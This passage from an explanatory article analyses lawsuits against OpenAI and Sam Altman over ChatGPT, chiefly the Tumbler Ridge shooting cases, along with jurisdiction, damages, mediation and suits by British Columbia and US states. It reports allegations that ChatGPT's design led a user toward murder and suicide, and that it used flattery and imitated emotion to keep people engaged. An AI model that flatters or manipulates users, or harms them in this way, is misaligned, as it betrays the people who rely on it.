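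The lawyers eventually agreed on a structure. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Schulman had appointed four co-lead lawyers, one lawyer to handle communications, and a steering committee of six. He said he would change the team if they did not work "collaboratively and without undue disagreement or delay". MLex did not name the eleven, so it is unclear whether any are from Edelson PC. The firm still represents the Raines and the bank, but it no longer has sole control over decisions about shared evidence.

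Edelson PC has much more control in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where it leads the representation of the families and survivors. It filed the April suits directly in federal court, and a state coordination judge has no power over federal cases. If it had filed them in a California state court, OpenAI generally could not have moved them to federal court, because a defendant sued in its home state cannot move a case on the ground that the plaintiffs are from elsewhere. The cases might then have gone to Schulman.

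The firm has not publicly said whether it chose federal court to stay out of JCCP 5431. The choice has a disadvantage for the plaintiffs, because federal verdicts normally must be unanimous, while nine of twelve jurors are enough in a California state court.

### The second suit over Soelberg and his mother

OpenAI also asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, so it would not run alongside the Adams case in the grouped state proceeding. The company accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favorable court and trying to recover damages twice, according to The Answer San Diego.

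OpenAI relied on a doctrine named after *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), which lets a federal judge step aside for a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg ruled on 13 April 2026 that OpenAI had treated this limited option as mandatory. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). A jury might find that ChatGPT's design led Soelberg to kill his mother without finding that it led him to kill himself, or the reverse. Seeborg called the two questions "not necessarily coextensive".

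The ruling is sensible, but it leaves OpenAI with the problem coordination was supposed to solve, because two juries in the same city could still hear much of the same evidence about the same conversations and reach opposite conclusions about GPT-4o.

Seeborg's decision does not bind Corley. *Colorado River* also applies when another case is already under way, while *forum non conveniens* can apply even if no other case has been filed, as long as one could be. If Maya Gebala's family had kept its British Columbia suit going, OpenAI could have told Corley that a Canadian court was already considering the same shooting.

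## What is the litigation meant to achieve, and how far has it got?

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are asking for a great deal of money, but on the day he filed the April suits, Jay Edelson said the "main goal" was to get OpenAI "to take a dangerous product off market and to act responsibly", according to CFJC Today. CFJC Today also reported a longer list of demands that his Canadian partner, John Rice, gave in September: compensation, punitive damages, the shooter's chat history, the internal documents about OpenAI's decision, safety reforms by major online platforms, and mandatory reporting of foreseeable violence to the police. The plaintiffs also want juries to decide the cases and to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

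### The billion dollars

It is unclear whether Edelson's figure of more than US$1 billion was for Maya Gebala's case alone or for all seven April suits together. He gave it while describing her injuries, but he may have been using her as an example. Split evenly among the seven suits, $1 billion is about $143 million each.

If he meant Maya alone, a large part of the money would probably have to be punitive damages, which the US Supreme Court has limited. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, and that the limit may be closer to an equal amount when the compensation is already large. To reach a total of $1 billion, a jury would have to award Maya $100 million in compensation at nine to one, or $500 million at one to one. Compensation of $100 million is conceivable for a child who may need care for the rest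 of her life, but $500 million would be extraordinary, and judges often reduce awards of that size.

Edelson admits that even $1 billion would not make "a big dent" in OpenAI's finances. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March, so $1 billion would be about 0.12 percent of its value. He thinks such a verdict would still "send a powerful statement". It could also give OpenAI a reason to spend more on preventing attacks, if the company expected to pay that much after every preventable one.

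### Why sue Altman?

To hold Altman personally liable in California, the plaintiffs have to show that he took part in the wrongful conduct himself, for instance by approving the decision not to call the RCMP, and not just that he runs the company. They allege that he took part, but they have not produced a document or a witness to prove it.

Some of the families plainly want him to answer for it in person. Maya's mother, Cia Edmonds, rejected his apology as "empty, soulless" and asked whether he had used ChatGPT to write it.

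The lawyers may have other reasons, though these are inferences that Edelson has not stated publicly. American courts often excuse a chief executive from testifying if lower-ranking employees can supply the same information. Being a defendant accused of approving the decision makes it harder for Altman to claim that protection. His name also attracts press coverage, which matters to a firm that relies on clients finding it.

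Other law firms also named Altman as a defendant in the November 2025 suits and in one of the Florida State University cases. Suing him is therefore common practice, and the old hostility between him and Edelson should not carry too much weight.

Edelson PC often brings a new type of case before anyone else, which also looks like strategy. The first judge to rule on a new question often influences the next, so it helps to begin with strong facts. Tumbler Ridge is a good case for testing a duty to warn because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account. But if Judge Corley rejects the duty even on these facts, plaintiffs with weaker cases will have to deal with her decision.

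### Could a court change ChatGPT?

Edelson did not say which "dangerous product" he wanted off the market. He may have meant GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already withdrawn from ChatGPT for most users in February 2026, two months before he sued. If he meant ChatGPT itself, a judge would be very unlikely to ban a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The April complaints are more specific. They say that OpenAI never promises the one measure that would help, stopping ChatGPT from "engaging with users about violence and self-harm". Read literally, such a ban would prevent ChatGPT from helping a student with an essay on the Second World War, or encouraging a suicidal person to call someone. A narrower order would be easier to defend. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI gave users clear instructions for opening new accounts, which made its ban on the shooter misleading. A judge could order the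 company to stop giving those instructions and to check more carefully for people it has banned.

Federal law may prevent even this. A plaintiff who asks a federal court for an order about future conduct has to show a real risk of being harmed in the future. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop. The US Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but could not get an order restricting chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. The Tumbler Ridge families will have trouble showing that another ChatGPT user is likely to attack them. Edelson may have made his stated main goal harder to reach by filing their cases in federal court, since this rule does not apply in the California state court where the Raines sued.

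Rice demands reforms by "major online platforms," but Corley could order only OpenAI and Altman to make changes, not Google or Meta. Only legislators could impose a reporting duty on the whole industry.

### What the plaintiffs have won

The table shows how far the plaintiffs had got by 5 December 2026.

| Aim | Progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | None reported | A verdict or a settlement |
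| Jury trial | The plaintiffs have asked for one | A trial date, and a ruling on OpenAI's requests to dismiss |
| Altman's personal liability | He is a defendant and has apologized | Proof that he approved the decision |
| Disclosure | The plaintiffs have the chat logs, and Corley has refused to keep them entirely secret | OpenAI's internal records of the decision |
| A safer ChatGPT | OpenAI has made changes of its own | A court order about its design |
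| Reports to the police | OpenAI has loosened its own criteria | A legal duty to report |

The plaintiffs have made the most progress on disclosure, but they still lack the documents that would show who made the decision and why.

It is hard to say how much the lawsuits influenced OpenAI's own changes. In September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The Raines had asked for something very similar. The timing suggests that their suit influenced the decision, although OpenAI was also facing bad publicity and questions from politicians. The Tumbler Ridge suits are less likely to have prompted the new reporting criteria, because OpenAI described those criteria to the Canadian government in February, before anyone had sued over the shooting.

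Only one known court order in Edelson PC's cases directly controls how OpenAI runs ChatGPT. In Jane Doe's suit, a judge ruled that her alleged stalker's account should stay blocked, a measure that protects only her.

### The failed mediation

The plaintiffs could also have got money, and perhaps promises about safety, through a settlement. Premier David Eby blames the thirty September suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. He also said the province intended to join the litigation as long as doing so did not get in the families' way, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

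Eby was not neutral, since his government sued OpenAI less than three weeks later. The closest thing to a statement of OpenAI's side is Jason Kwon's promise of good faith, made the day before Eby spoke. Kwon could have meant it and still thought the mediation was not worth continuing. Mediation talks are normally confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to learn what anyone offered.

OpenAI had understandable reasons not to settle in the summer, though they may not have been its actual reasons. The plaintiffs' lawyers had promised at least two dozen more suits, and the province was preparing its own, so a deal with the first seven families would not have ended the dispute. OpenAI was also about to ask Corley to send the cases to Canada, where many of them would be worth far less. The plaintiffs had an incentive to file the remaining suits and show OpenAI how much it could owe. Leaving mediation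 isn't evidence of negligence, and a jury would not normally hear about it.

### The planned share offering

Several plaintiffs have suggested that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. The April complaints allege that the company knew proper safeguards would reduce its market share. The teacher Deidre Rushlow connected the deaths to OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. "And for what? So OpenAI could get to an IPO?" she asked in a statement that CFJC Today quoted.

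Her anger is understandable, but there is no public evidence that the IPO affected the June 2025 decision. OpenAI had not even finished the corporate restructuring that made an offering practical by then. Kwon denies that politics or public relations played any part, though he has not specifically addressed the IPO.

The offering may matter more to what happens next. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious lawsuits to investors, who dislike open-ended risks. OpenAI might therefore pay more to settle before an IPO than afterwards. This is speculation based on how companies usually behave, and neither side has said that the IPO influenced the mediation.

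### What British Columbia and the school district want

British Columbia filed its suit on 21 September (Jamaica Observer, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, 2026), though much of the coverage appeared the next day.

British Columbia wants money for the town's recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province says it has had to pay for mental health care and a new school to replace the one being demolished. In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, Kyla Lee distinguishes this suit from the families' claims because the province is seeking its own costs, not damages for grief.

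The province's claim that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety team relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, so it does not seem to add a new source to the families' account.

The province also says that OpenAI has not delivered the reforms it promised after the shooting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI disagrees. The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* reports that the company said in July it had "already strengthened our safeguards", including how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Both could be right, because part of the complaint from the attorney general, Niki Sharma, was about help for survivors and families, which changes to ChatGPT would not provide.

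Sharma has compared the suit to the province's cases against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because British Columbia passed special laws for the tobacco and opioid litigation, and it has no such law to use against OpenAI in California. Those laws gave it a direct right to recover health-care costs and let it prove its case with population-wide statistics. American courts also often refuse to let a government recover the cost of ordinary public services, such as police and ambulances, from a wrongdoer unless a statute allows it. The cost of the school is a different kind of loss, but a judge might still ask whether the building had to be demolished.

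Even with a special law, the province waited more than two decades for the tobacco companies to agree to pay. It filed its main suit in 2001, and a court approved the national settlement in 2025.

School District 59, the local district, had a smaller public role. In September, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) described the province as working with the district's board of education, and by mid-November the district was suing too. Press reports have given little detail about its claims. If the district and the province both seek the cost of the new school, they will have to establish which of them is paying for it, because OpenAI can't be made to pay for the same building twice.

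### Florida and eight other states

In June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman. As Bond reported, Florida says they failed to warn people that ChatGPT could be dangerous and marketed it as safe and reliable, including for children.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Each sued in its own courts, but they share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous AI agents.

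The states say OpenAI kept up a façade of safety. Their examples include its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the app's age rating of 12+ or 13+.

A suit of this kind avoids several of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' problems. The state mainly has to prove that OpenAI's statements to its customers were misleading. It doesn't have to establish that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers in another country, or prove what the police would have done with a warning. But a win would not show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and the families might not receive any of the money. Nine state courts could also reach different conclusions about the same statements.

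### The social media precedent

Many of these arguments come from the suits against social media companies. Those plaintiffs challenged the design of the platforms instead of individual posts, used the companies' internal documents as evidence, and brought large numbers of cases at once. In August 2026, after losing the Los Angeles trial over a young woman's mental health, Meta settled claims over teenagers' use of its platforms. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and suggest it may have made the attorneys general more eager to pursue further cases. They see strong similarities in the October suits, which accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged, much as earlier suits accused Meta of making its platforms addictive.

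The settlement shows that a large technology company will sometimes pay to end such claims, but it doesn't bind OpenAI or decide any legal questions about chatbots.

The comparison works best for the states' suits and reasonably well for the suicide cases, where plaintiffs say a product harmed its own users. It works much less well for Tumbler Ridge. Lawyers suing Meta could use research on large numbers of teenagers to argue that a feature was harmful, but the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to explain what one user did and what a few employees decided about her. A jury can't learn from population statistics whether a call to the RCMP would have stopped her.

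What OpenAI should fix is also less clear. A social media company can turn off autoplay or late-night notifications for every child, but OpenAI needs ChatGPT to distinguish between a frightened teenager, a crime writer and a future killer, who may all type similar things. A settlement would be harder to design too, because Meta faced thousands of fairly similar claims, whereas the roughly 80 suits against OpenAI involve suicides, psychosis, stalking and shootings, with very different evidence about what the company knew.

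### Are lawsuits a good way to make safety rules?

Some lawyers with no stake in the Tumbler Ridge suits have doubts about them. Colin Doyle, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, said that the American legal system generally "disfavors" making companies responsible for the "independent actions of others", according to LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*. Besides this obstacle in current law, there are practical reasons not to use lawsuits to write rules for a whole industry.

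A jury in a Tumbler Ridge case would know that the threat was real. It would not see the other worrying conversations that OpenAI's staff reviewed in June 2025, most of which presumably led to no violence. People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were, so the jury might set a standard that seems obvious in this case but works badly in the others.

The threat of lawsuits also pushes companies to watch everyone closely and report too many people, since that would be the cheapest policy. A company that fails to report a killer may face a demand for a billion dollars. If it reports a harmless teenager who was writing a horror story, the family may be upset but will rarely sue, and the public will probably never hear about it. Kwon says that OpenAI's standards "strive to balance security and privacy", but lawsuits by victims put pressure on companies only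 to improve security.

Critics can also object to how publicly the plaintiffs' lawyers have made their case. The lawyers accuse Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, of overruling the safety team, and in September Edelson told Bond that Lehane had been thinking about the "political and public relations fallout". The complaints allege his involvement with less certainty, and OpenAI denies it. If the denial is true, Edelson has damaged the reputation of a man who cannot clear his name at trial because he isn't a defendant. OpenAI has also made its case in public, and it could help settle whether Lehane was involved by releasing the relevant records.

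The best reply to the general criticism is that no regulator is doing the job. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that there was nothing close to "a meaningful regulatory regime" with independent authority over the AI companies. He overstates this a little, since British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating OpenAI and American states can enforce their consumer laws. But none of them has set a general rule for when an AI company must report a violent user to the police. Canada's last attempt at a broad AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

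A legislature could consult the police, psychiatrists and privacy experts, look at false alarms as well as missed threats, and apply one rule to every company. Judges can't do most of that. But the families could file a complaint within weeks and force OpenAI to respond, whereas they could not make a legislature act. They also want compensation for what has already happened, which a new reporting rule would not give them.

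The provincial government has pursued both legislation and litigation. In a statement, the B.C. government (2026) called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for AI companies. On the day of the April filings, Eby said there was no need to wait for a lawsuit in California before acting. Five months later, the province had filed its own lawsuit, and Sharma was still urging the federal government to legislate.
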